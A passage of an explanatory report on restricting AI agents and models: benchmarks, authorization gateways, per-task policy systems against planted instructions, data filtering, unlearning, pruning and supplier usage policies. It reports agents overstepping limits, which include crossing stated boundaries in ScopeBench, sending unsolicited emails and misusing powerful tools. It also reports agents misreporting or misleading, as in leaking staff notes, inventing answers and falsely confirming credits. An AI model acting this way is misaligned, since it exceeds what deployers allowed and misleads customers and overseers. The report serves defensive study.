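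Agents also go wrong when no one is attacking them. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" error, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. In a case from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to send several people their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, didn't notice that the switch had failed, and sent Mark's password to Mike. The agent's task required sending messages, so a list of permitted tools would not have prevented this mistake.

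### How well agents keep to a stated boundary

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often agents obey such instructions. It used 30 simulated security reviews of websites, in which the agent has to find a hidden code. Each agent attempted every review both without restrictions, to show whether it had the skill, and with a written boundary. The code was always outside the boundary, so an obedient agent would search where it was allowed to and then stop without finding the code.

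An agent that handed in the code must therefore have crossed the boundary. Other crossings can't be proved this way, so a second model read the full record of every remaining run and judged whether the agent had done anything forbidden.

Eight models each did 180 runs with a boundary, 1,440 in total. The codes proved 227 violations, and the judging model found another 331. In 46 of those 331, the agent had obtained the code by a forbidden action but had not handed it in.

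The share of runs with a violation ranged from 13% to 66% across the models. Skill alone doesn't explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.8 found the code in 81% of its unrestricted runs and crossed the boundary in 30% of its restricted ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 71% and crossed the boundary in 66%. The model with the fewest violations, Trinity Large Thinking, found the code in only 12% of its unrestricted runs, so it may often have lacked the skill to do anything forbidden.

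These rates are probably somewhat high because the judging model was too strict. An expert reviewed 50 of the runs the model had flagged and confirmed violations in 36, but found none in 50 runs the model had cleared. Correcting for this lowers the range to roughly 4% to 62%.

Caldwell and colleagues also warn that the rates are upper bounds for the same agents on tasks with a permitted route to the goal. In ScopeBench the goal and the boundary always conflict, whereas most office tasks have a legitimate solution. The benchmark's tasks also resemble hacking competitions, which might make a model more careful or encourage it to treat the boundary as part of a game.

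In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a calendar reader or with a tool that also opened emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the narrow ones. In 5 tasks GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately, in 13 it did so after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 it did so after two had failed.

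Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the most violations in ScopeBench, had the lowest rate of the eleven models in this test. Unlike ScopeBench, this test did not forbid the powerful tools, but the contrast suggests that ScopeBench's figures reflect behaviour under unusual pressure.

Better wording helps somewhat. *ScopeBench* found no consistent difference between a casually worded boundary and a formal one with numbered rules. Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer narrow tools helped only a little once errors accumulated. Labelling each tool with how much power it gives the agent worked better. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labels reduced the selection of over-privileged tools in every model where the problem was measurable, but recommends labels only in combination with outside enforcement.

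*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios in which another model pressed them to act unsafely. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Most models did so less often when warned that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited than when told that they were trusted. This general warning helped least when agents had misleading information or a long task to keep track of.

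### Following one refund through a check

The alternative is to withhold permission under the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access that the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents. A deployer can limit which tools the agent sees, when and with what arguments it can call them, how much data they return, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent.

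AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as "an untrusted actor" and putting the check outside it. The article describes a gateway, ordinary software between the agent and its tools. Suppose a shop uses this gateway with two of the article's example rules, one that permits refunds under $500 and one that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A customer asks for $120 back on a coffee grinder she bought three weeks ago.

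1. She logs in, and the shop's login system issues a signed token that identifies her.
2. The agent asks the gateway which tools it has. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always refuse, so the model never learns that those tools exist.
3. The model writes a call to the refund tool, with the order date and the amount.
4. The gateway compares the call with the rules. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.
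5. This call passes, so the gateway sends it to the refund tool. If the model had asked for $600, the gateway would have refused, however persuasive the customer had been.

The model can't alter the signed token, but the check also relies on the date and amount, which the model supplies. According to AWS's documentation, a rule can read the values in the call, which means it can't look up the order in the shop's records. If the model enters the wrong date, a refund on a two-year-old order could pass. The refund tool should therefore look up the date itself.

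The rules also apply to each call separately. An agent that can't pay $1,200 at once could make three payments of $400, and each would pass. To catch this, the shop needs to keep a running total in its own payment software.

People can also write a rule that differs slightly from what they meant. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount *less than* 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS's software for detecting contradictory or redundant rules would probably not catch this mistake, because the rule is consistent.

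### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online kitchenware shop builds an agent only to handle refunds. The agent needs four tools and also writes replies to customers. The limits and amounts in this example are invented.

| What the agent can do | Limits | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Only the logged-in customer's orders, without card numbers or staff notes | It misreads the order and turns down a valid claim |
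| Check a return | Read only, for the same orders | It relies on a warehouse record that is wrong |
| Issue a refund | Within 90 days, to the original payment method, up to the price paid less earlier refunds; $200 per customer and $5,000 in total per day | It pays for a pan that the customer falsely says arrived broken |
| Pass a case to staff | Can open a case but not approve one | It sends staff hundreds of simple cases |
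| Reply in the chat | No check on tool calls applies | It promises money that it cannot pay |

The agent doesn't need a browser, a code runner, a general email account or permission to edit orders. If a customer persuades it to write Python, it can only show the code in the chat, not run it.

The refund tool should accept only an order number and an item, then look up the price, the date and the payment method itself. UpDoc similarly keeps the calculation of the insulin dose out of the conversation. A customer could still talk the agent into refunding the wrong item, but not into paying more than the item cost.

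The caps limit the loss even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. Twenty-five dishonest customers receiving $200 each would reach the daily cap of $5,000. However, if the shop normally refunds $4,000 a day, honest customers will also reach that cap in the first week of January, and staff will have to handle the remaining requests.

The conversation can continue after the check refuses a call. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who had paid with a gift card wanted $989.70 refunded to his Mastercard. The check blocked the refund call and returned the reason to the model. The model explained the rule, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second call passed.

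Some of a shop's rules concern the conversation. For example, staff may have to verify a customer's identity or get her explicit agreement before they act. Checking only the tool call can't show whether the agent has done so. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds a second model that reads the whole conversation, compares it with a checklist for the tool, and either passes the call or tells the agent what is missing. But a customer could mislead the second model as well as the agent. Where possible, the shop would do better to have her confirm a refund by pressing a button, because ordinary software can check that she pressed it.

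The limit on staff notes addresses a failure recorded in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). An agent legitimately read a customer's profile to decide whether she qualified for a refund on a pair of headphones. It reasoned that it should not reveal the profile's internal flags, but then told her that the notes raised concerns about her past refunds. If the tool had returned only "eligible" or "needs review", the agent would have had no notes to disclose.

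### Writing new rules for each task

The kitchenware shop can write its rules once because its agent's job stays the same, but a personal assistant's job changes with every request. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is right when the user asks to refund a friend, and theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or in neither. In a software development example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository, but its next task may be to fix a fault, which requires writing code.

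Researchers have therefore built systems that write a new policy for each task. A model turns the user's request into rules, and ordinary software enforces them. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed one such system, Conseca. The model that writes the rules sees the user's request, along with information that the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails, so an attacker can't change the rules by sending an email.

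In a test of Conseca on 20 office tasks involving files and email, each run five times, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that blocked every change.

The test also included a planted email that asked the reader to forward messages about security problems. Under the permissive fixed policy, the agent could forward them during any task, whereas Conseca allowed this only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca was about as useful as the permissive policy and considerably safer, although this was a small test of an early prototype.

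Conseca has trouble when the task depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. If a user writes "do what my manager's email asks", the model that writes the rules can't know which tools the agent will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates the rules as the agent works. Ordinary software checks whether each update allows anything new. The system automatically applies updates that only narrow the rules, but somebody has to approve any that widen them. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, 6% of updates needed approval.

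Planted instructions succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo without Progent, but only 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another test set, Progent cut their success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests the researchers automatically approved every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

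Sapien, built by Tiffany and colleagues at Google, can also control the order of an agent's actions and limit them based on what the agent has found. Suppose the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week". A simple list of permitted tools would let the agent pay anyone any amount. Sapien's rules require the agent to read the recent transactions first, then allow it to pay only a sender and an amount listed there.

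Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming an attacker already controlled the agent, then checking whether Sapien's rules left any way to achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the rules blocked 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse the tools each task needs, Sapien blocked 65% of attacks and the list blocked 32%. These figures aren't comparable with Progent's, because Shi and colleagues counted how often planted instructions worked on an agent that might have ignored them even without Progent.

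Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without rules. Some failed because the model that wrote the rules guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One rule was written for "London Luxury Hotel", for example, when the database had "London Luxury". Writing the rules also took time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, which hardly matters for a job running in the background. On the short AgentDojo tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, a delay that a customer in a chat window would notice.

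### What permissions cannot settle

A rule can restrict an action only if the tool call reveals it. Software can easily check a payment call, which contains a recipient and an amount. A call to a code runner contains a whole program, and it is far harder to work out everything the program might do. Tiffany and colleagues avoided this problem by disabling Toolathlon's Python tool for every agent and having Sapien's rules specify which terminal commands its agents could run. Their results therefore provide little evidence about agents with unrestricted code runners.

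Browsers and other general software raise a similar difficulty, since a click can either open a page or place an order. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes rules that depend on both the function and the user's intent, but developers have to anticipate those intents. Where possible, deployers should replace a broad tool with a narrow one. For example, a shop's agent doesn't need the courier's website to track a parcel if it has a tool that returns the parcel's status.

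Vague purposes are hard to enforce. If a user asks Sapien to "handle my inbox", Sapien has to allow almost anything a person might do with email. If the user says "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs, it allows a reply to either. Companies write vague purposes too. An agent told to keep customers happy might reasonably give $20 to someone whose parcel was late, and no software can determine whether the company meant to allow that. The agent could ask a person each time, but AWS warns that people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as the attacks they stop.

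An agent can give bad advice or make false statements without calling a tool. One of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo is to make the agent write a particular sentence. This goal accounts for 36% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, since it gave Sapien no action to check. An agent can also make false statements when no one is attacking it. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent was asking a colleague to approve the deletion of some code repositories when she asked a question that its information didn't cover. It invented an answer of "1-2 weeks", and she might have based her decision on it.

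*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes several refund cases in which an agent can stay within its permissions and still mislead a customer. In one, a user tells the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue credits. If the agent sends the confirmation anyway, it tells the customer something false. In another, the company itself instructs the agent to tell customers that a request is with Finance when nobody has sent it there.

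Deployers still depend on instructions and filters to control what an agent says, and both sometimes fail. They can reduce the damage by using other software to provide the most important facts. If the kitchenware shop's payment system emails a confirmation after each refund, and customers are told in the chat to expect one, a customer who gets no email will know that the refund hasn't gone through.

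## Can unneeded capabilities be removed from the model itself?

Prompts, filters and tool permissions leave the model's abilities intact, so an agent without a code runner can still write Python. A developer could instead try to build a model that lacks the unneeded ability. This works fairly well for a distinct body of knowledge, such as virology, if the developer leaves it out of the training data. Removing knowledge from a trained model is much less reliable. Nobody seems to have cut a general-purpose model down to one job, such as selling kitchenware, and confirmed that its other skills were gone.

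Researchers have tried four main approaches:

- Data filtering removes text about a subject before training, so that the model never learns it.
- Unlearning trains a finished model further, to make it worse at one subject while preserving the rest.
- A developer can train a small model only on the task it needs. This often involves distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.
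- Pruning deletes the parts of a trained network that the task seems not to use.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that know little about biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data, and measured this knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

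The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge hardly declined. They did better on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. In the original question set, always picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject.

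However, the filtered models still did well when each question came with a research abstract containing the answer, because they lacked the facts but could use information in the prompt. A deployer that connects such a model to web search may therefore restore much of the knowledge the developer left out. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when further training and supplied text were used together.

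Filtering can be more precise than deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens and kept the surrounding text. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of general biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model took about 7,000 times as much computing power to train as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. For a model trained with whole documents removed, the multiple was about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology.

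A model that lacks medical knowledge may still answer medical questions. One of Rathi and Radford's models replied that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, and another described bone cysts as bacteria. Such answers could be worse for a shop's customer than those of a model that knows some medicine, so the deployer still needs the model to refuse. The model trained without medical tokens was easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered one.

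Filtering is also cheap to reverse for anyone who can retrain the model and has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard now costs less than $100. Getting the text may be the bigger obstacle, because the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity test materials that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make.

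Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80, even in a model with 3 billion parameters. These models have a very narrow purpose, but they could still help someone design a dangerous virus.

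### Has the model forgotten, or is it hiding the answer?

Filtering has to happen before training, so developers would much rather edit a model they already have. In unlearning, they collect one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain, then train it to predict the first badly while keeping its performance on the second. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" or disrupt its internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

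A low score afterwards is hard to interpret. The knowledge may be gone, or the training may only have suppressed it, so that the model still holds the information but no longer produces it when asked in the usual way. Researchers tell these apart by trying to get the knowledge back without teaching it again:

1. They reword the questions or add a few examples. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that this could raise accuracy more than tenfold after two unlearning methods.
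2. They train the model on unrelated text. If its knowledge of virology returns after it reads about something else, it must have had that knowledge all along. Doshi and Stickland recovered almost all the original performance this way.
3. They teach the model some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that nobody could work out from the first group. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered 88% of the original accuracy with this test.
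4. They compare how fast the model relearns with how fast a model learns that never saw the material. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an unlearned model caught up with about a thirteenth of the text that a token-filtered one needed.

A model that fails any of the four tests still has some of the capability, but better elicitation might recover the capability even from a model that passes them all.

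Recent methods have not solved the problem. For *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted invented personal details in models and applied twenty published unlearning methods to them. They then ran each model as an agent and read its reasoning, tool calls and summaries as well as its answers. None of the methods demonstrably removed the information. Some models still gave it when asked directly, and others became useless as agents. One model, trained to refuse, resisted every attempt at extraction, but the researchers could not show that the information was gone.

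Distillation can make unlearning last. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a new model from scratch to imitate one whose knowledge had been suppressed. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, which no longer show that knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that the new model can match one trained solely on harmless data. But training a second model loses much of the saving that made unlearning attractive.

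How much it matters that a capability is suppressed rather than removed depends on who might undo the suppression. For a bank's customers, who can't retrain its model, the first test matters most. But the bank could undo the suppression by accident when it adapts the model to its own emails. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), ordinary training on a harmless, unrelated task can bring forgotten knowledge back.

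### Why skills are hard to separate

The filtering experiments removed only one subject, whereas purpose limitation would require removing roughly everything except one job. But a shop assistant has to understand complaints, compare products and work out whether a table will fit in a kitchen. These tasks use the same general language and reasoning as writing essays and giving legal advice.

Even programming may be hard to leave out. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model trained partly on code did better on most reasoning tasks, including many that had nothing to do with code, but later results are more mixed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that code helped on average across a large collection of tasks but could hurt on those involving language or knowledge of the world. *The Magic Correlations*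 (2026) links more code to better scientific and social reasoning but worse physical reasoning. A version of Amazon's Rufus trained without Python might be worse at comparing laptops and better at something else, and Amazon would have to train it to find out.

Skills can also build on one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed this by training small networks on rows of zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to determine whether four particular digits contained an odd number of ones. A hard task required the same for all sixteen digits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did.

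The networks probably learned the simple tasks first and then combined them. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But the puzzle offers one plausible reason why a model trained only on shop conversations might handle them badly.

Overlap also limits what filtering can achieve. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics. A model trained without stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories.

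Roland and colleagues also tried to keep skills apart during training. Their method, GRAM, gives a network a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for most customers and leave it on for a trusted laboratory.

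One GRAM model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth as much training as those five combined. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject, GRAM removed the chosen skills more thoroughly than filtering did, apparently because the model also tended to store what it learned from unlabelled virology text in the virology module. An earlier design without a shared core did badly because each module had to learn basic language from very little text. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate skills that overlap heavily. They have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

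ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, during training. Anthropic did not specifically train the later Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity, and it attributes any skill the model has there to "general capability gains". Its Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better on almost all the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reports. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at hacking partly to the lack of specific training. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't show how much effect the omission had. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead relied on safeguards outside the model, using the same model as Mythos 5 but blocking high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

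### Cutting a network down

Michaud and colleagues found that skills are usually spread across a network, so developers usually can't narrow a model to shopping, for example, just by keeping one part and pruning the rest. They trained small networks on two unrelated groups of puzzles, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one group. In many cases, a little retraining partly restored the ability to solve the other group as well. In their main example, a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero before pruning removed that second ability permanently.

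Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python. Pruning and then retraining took less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach a given size and quality. But after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the network apparently had no separate Python region to preserve. They did not test what else the pruned models could do, so their results support pruning as a way to save resources but provide little evidence about whether it removes other capabilities.

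Many newer models are easier to cut because part of the network is divided into blocks called "experts", only a few of which process each token. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) recorded which experts OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used while translating, then deleted the least used. The table shows the average quality of translations between English and five other languages on two test sets, scored from 0 to 1.

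| Model | Parameters | FLoRes | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, complete | 20.9 billion | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| Half of its experts deleted | 11.3 billion | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| Three quarters deleted, then briefly retrained | 6.6 billion | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| TranslateGemma-4B, a small general model adapted for translation | 4.3 billion | 0.945 | 0.852 |
| NLLB-200, built only for translation | 3.3 billion | 0.918 | 0.784 |

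Half the experts were almost irrelevant to translation, but the remaining half may still be able to do more than translate. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports halving the experts in another model, using maths problems to decide what to keep. The reduced model still averaged 49% on general knowledge tests, where guessing would score about 25%.

The savings are also mostly limited to memory. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out that removing a quarter of a model's experts cuts its memory use by about a quarter but leaves the time per request almost unchanged, because the model still uses the same number of experts for each token.

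### Small models can still be general

A small model trained for one task can keep nearly all its other capabilities, so a company that buys one may be getting a more general system than it assumes. *PragReST* (2026) describes training models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters to understand implied meaning, as when "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window. The smaller model gained this skill, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 71.6% to 70.7%. When allowed eight attempts at each problem from a difficult mathematics competition, it still solved 80% of them, the same share as before.

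TranslateGemma may well have kept other abilities too, since its developers built it from a general model. A deployer that wants a narrow model should therefore test a small model for out-of-scope capabilities as it would a large one.

The form of a model's output can limit what it can do more than its size does. For their filtering work, Rathi and Radford needed a classifier to decide whether each token was medical. A pair of models with 122 million parameters in total scored 0.880 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while a general model with 395 million scored 0.812. Whatever its parameters contain, the classifier can only return a label, just as the old loan-scoring programs could only return a number.

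### Choosing between a restricted large model and a small one

Most deployers can't filter training data or build a model with removable modules. They can put restrictions around a large model or adapt a small, downloadable one.

| | Restricted large model | Specialised small model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little at the start, more for each request | Data, training and hosting at the start, usually less for each request |
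| Quality | Copes better with unusual or mixed requests | Can match a large model on a fixed task, but often does worse outside it |
| Upkeep | New tests whenever the supplier changes the model | New training when the task changes, though the company decides when |
| Assurance | Depends on how well the restrictions hold | Better if the output is only a label or a number; otherwise needs the same tests |

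Cost depends mostly on the number of conversations. Suppose a small model costs a bank €50,000 a year more to build and maintain than a restricted large one, but saves half a cent per conversation. The bank would need ten million conversations a year to break even, and at 200,000 a month it would have only 2.4 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest why Kate Leggett of Forrester called small specialised models the most expensive option.

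Small models can work well for translation. TranslateGemma matched or beat a model nearly five times its size. But NLLB-200, which only translates, did worse than both on average, so specialisation alone doesn't guarantee quality. *Efficient Multilingual Neural Machine Translation via Corpus-Driven Vocabulary Pruning* (2026) suggests that even narrower training, on formal documents alone, can make small English–Arabic models worse at other kinds of text. A company that used such a model for contracts would have to retrain or replace it before translating customer reviews.

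Small models also suit sorting tasks, such as sending messages to the right department or checking whether a question is on topic. They are a poor choice for open conversation. Checking a whole menu against a customer's pasted list of dietary restrictions, as in the restaurant example, still requires a more general model.

A kitchenware shop could use both. A small classifier could sort incoming messages, ordinary software could answer the simple ones from order records, and a large model could handle the rest. The large model would keep its unneeded abilities, but it would receive fewer messages, and the shop could focus its testing and restrictions on those.

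## Can a model's supplier enforce limits on use by contract?

To build on another company's model, a deployer has to accept the supplier's usage policy, which sets contractual limits on what anyone may do with the model. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can enforce these limits quickly by cutting off a customer's access. Finding out that a customer has broken the limits is harder, and a customer that loses one model can often switch to another.

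### Forbidden uses and conditional ones

Unlike an intended purpose, a usage policy mostly lists forbidden uses and leaves everything else open. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit fraud, political campaigning, weapons development and real-money gambling, among other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has many of the same prohibitions and also bans sexually explicit content. Both companies restrict training other models on their models' outputs. OpenAI says this is for safety, because the new model can gain abilities without the safeguards, but the rule also protects its business.

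Anthropic sets conditions on use in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI produced it. The table applies both policies to five possible uses.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An employer ranks job applicants | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and applicants must know about the AI |
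| A bank's assistant recommends a fund to a customer | Requires a licensed professional's involvement if such advice needs a licence | Requires review by a qualified person first, and the customer must know about the AI |
| A toymaker builds a talking bear | Forbids exposing children to sexual or violent content | Requires compliance with separate guidelines for products that serve minors |
| An army selects targets | Forbids using the model for weapons, though OpenAI can grant exceptions to some rules | Forbids it, though a government contract may adjust the rules |
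| A restaurant's chatbot writes Python | No rule against it | No rule against it |

Neither supplier requires a restaurant's chatbot to discuss only food, so the restaurant has to impose that limit itself. Anthropic's conditions also stop short of excluding recruitment, although under the European Commission's draft guidelines a provider would be expected to exclude it to avoid high-risk status.

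For equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that any limits on speed, force or dose come from a controller that doesn't depend on the model. UpDoc has much the same arrangement for insulin doses.

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to ordinary purpose limitation when they make exceptions. OpenAI can approve an otherwise prohibited use, but the approval covers only that use, by a particular partner, under specific conditions. Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards. In these cases the supplier knows who the customer is and what it plans to do.

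### How suppliers check

OpenAI used to know what its other customers were building too. Its policy changelog shows that in 2021 it set requirements case by case and did not allow products that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. These changes made the models much easier to build on, but OpenAI no longer had a register of customers' applications.

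The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested how five suppliers vet new customers and published the results in March 2026. According to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. It also found at least five toys marketed as using Google's Gemini models, although Google forbids the use of those models in products for minors.

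An applicant can lie about its plans. But RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, said that if she were a supplier, she would at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children. The supplier could then test those products first.

Monitoring has a different weakness. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help ensure that its services don't harm minors, but they analyze mainly text, and a frank answer about sex may be fine in an adult's health app but unacceptable from a teddy bear. The system prompt would often reveal which product is in use, so a supplier could search for prompts that describe toys and apply stricter rules to those conversations. Neither policy mentions such a search.

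If Anthropic suspects a customer of a breach, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets customers appeal. In January 2024 it removed the account of the developer behind Dean.Bot, a bot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI said the developer had knowingly broken its rules on campaigning and impersonation, according to iTnews Asia's *OpenAI suspends bot developer for US Democratic presidential hopeful*.

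These sanctions don't work for an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers. The company that released it can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it can't monitor how people use the model or cut off their access. It would have to learn of a breach some other way, work out who was responsible and probably go to court. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, don't restrict what people use the model for. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B, the model that researchers cut down for translation, under that licence.

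### The Kumma teddy bear

In November 2025 the Singapore toymaker FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models because of what its teddy bear, Kumma, said. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual report on toy safety, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, three of which worked well enough to test fully. One was Kumma, which sold for $99. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose other models on a web page. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear.

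Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. When they raised sex or drugs early in a conversation, it tended to give some information and then change the subject. Its restrictions failed in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. It discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned.

Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, which FoloToy later described as "edge-case prompts". This suggests such conversations would be rare, but it is a weaker defence of a bear that introduces sexual topics itself, since a child could reach them after one stray word. OpenAI had already acknowledged this kind of failure in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

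OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but lets toymakers build on its models if they keep minors safe. Cross told Landymore that it makes no sense to leave that responsibility to anyone with a credit card. A toymaker could in principle build something safer than ChatGPT. Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok (unrelated to xAI's model), refused most questions about dangerous objects and stayed within its limits in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may well have used a similar model with better restrictions.

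PIRG published its report on 13 November, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day. Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then halted sales of all its products for a safety audit. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged Kumma before PIRG did.

The suspension also could not address everything in the report. When Kumma explained step by step how to light a match, it was running a model from the French company Mistral, which OpenAI did not control.

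### Which model did Kumma use next?

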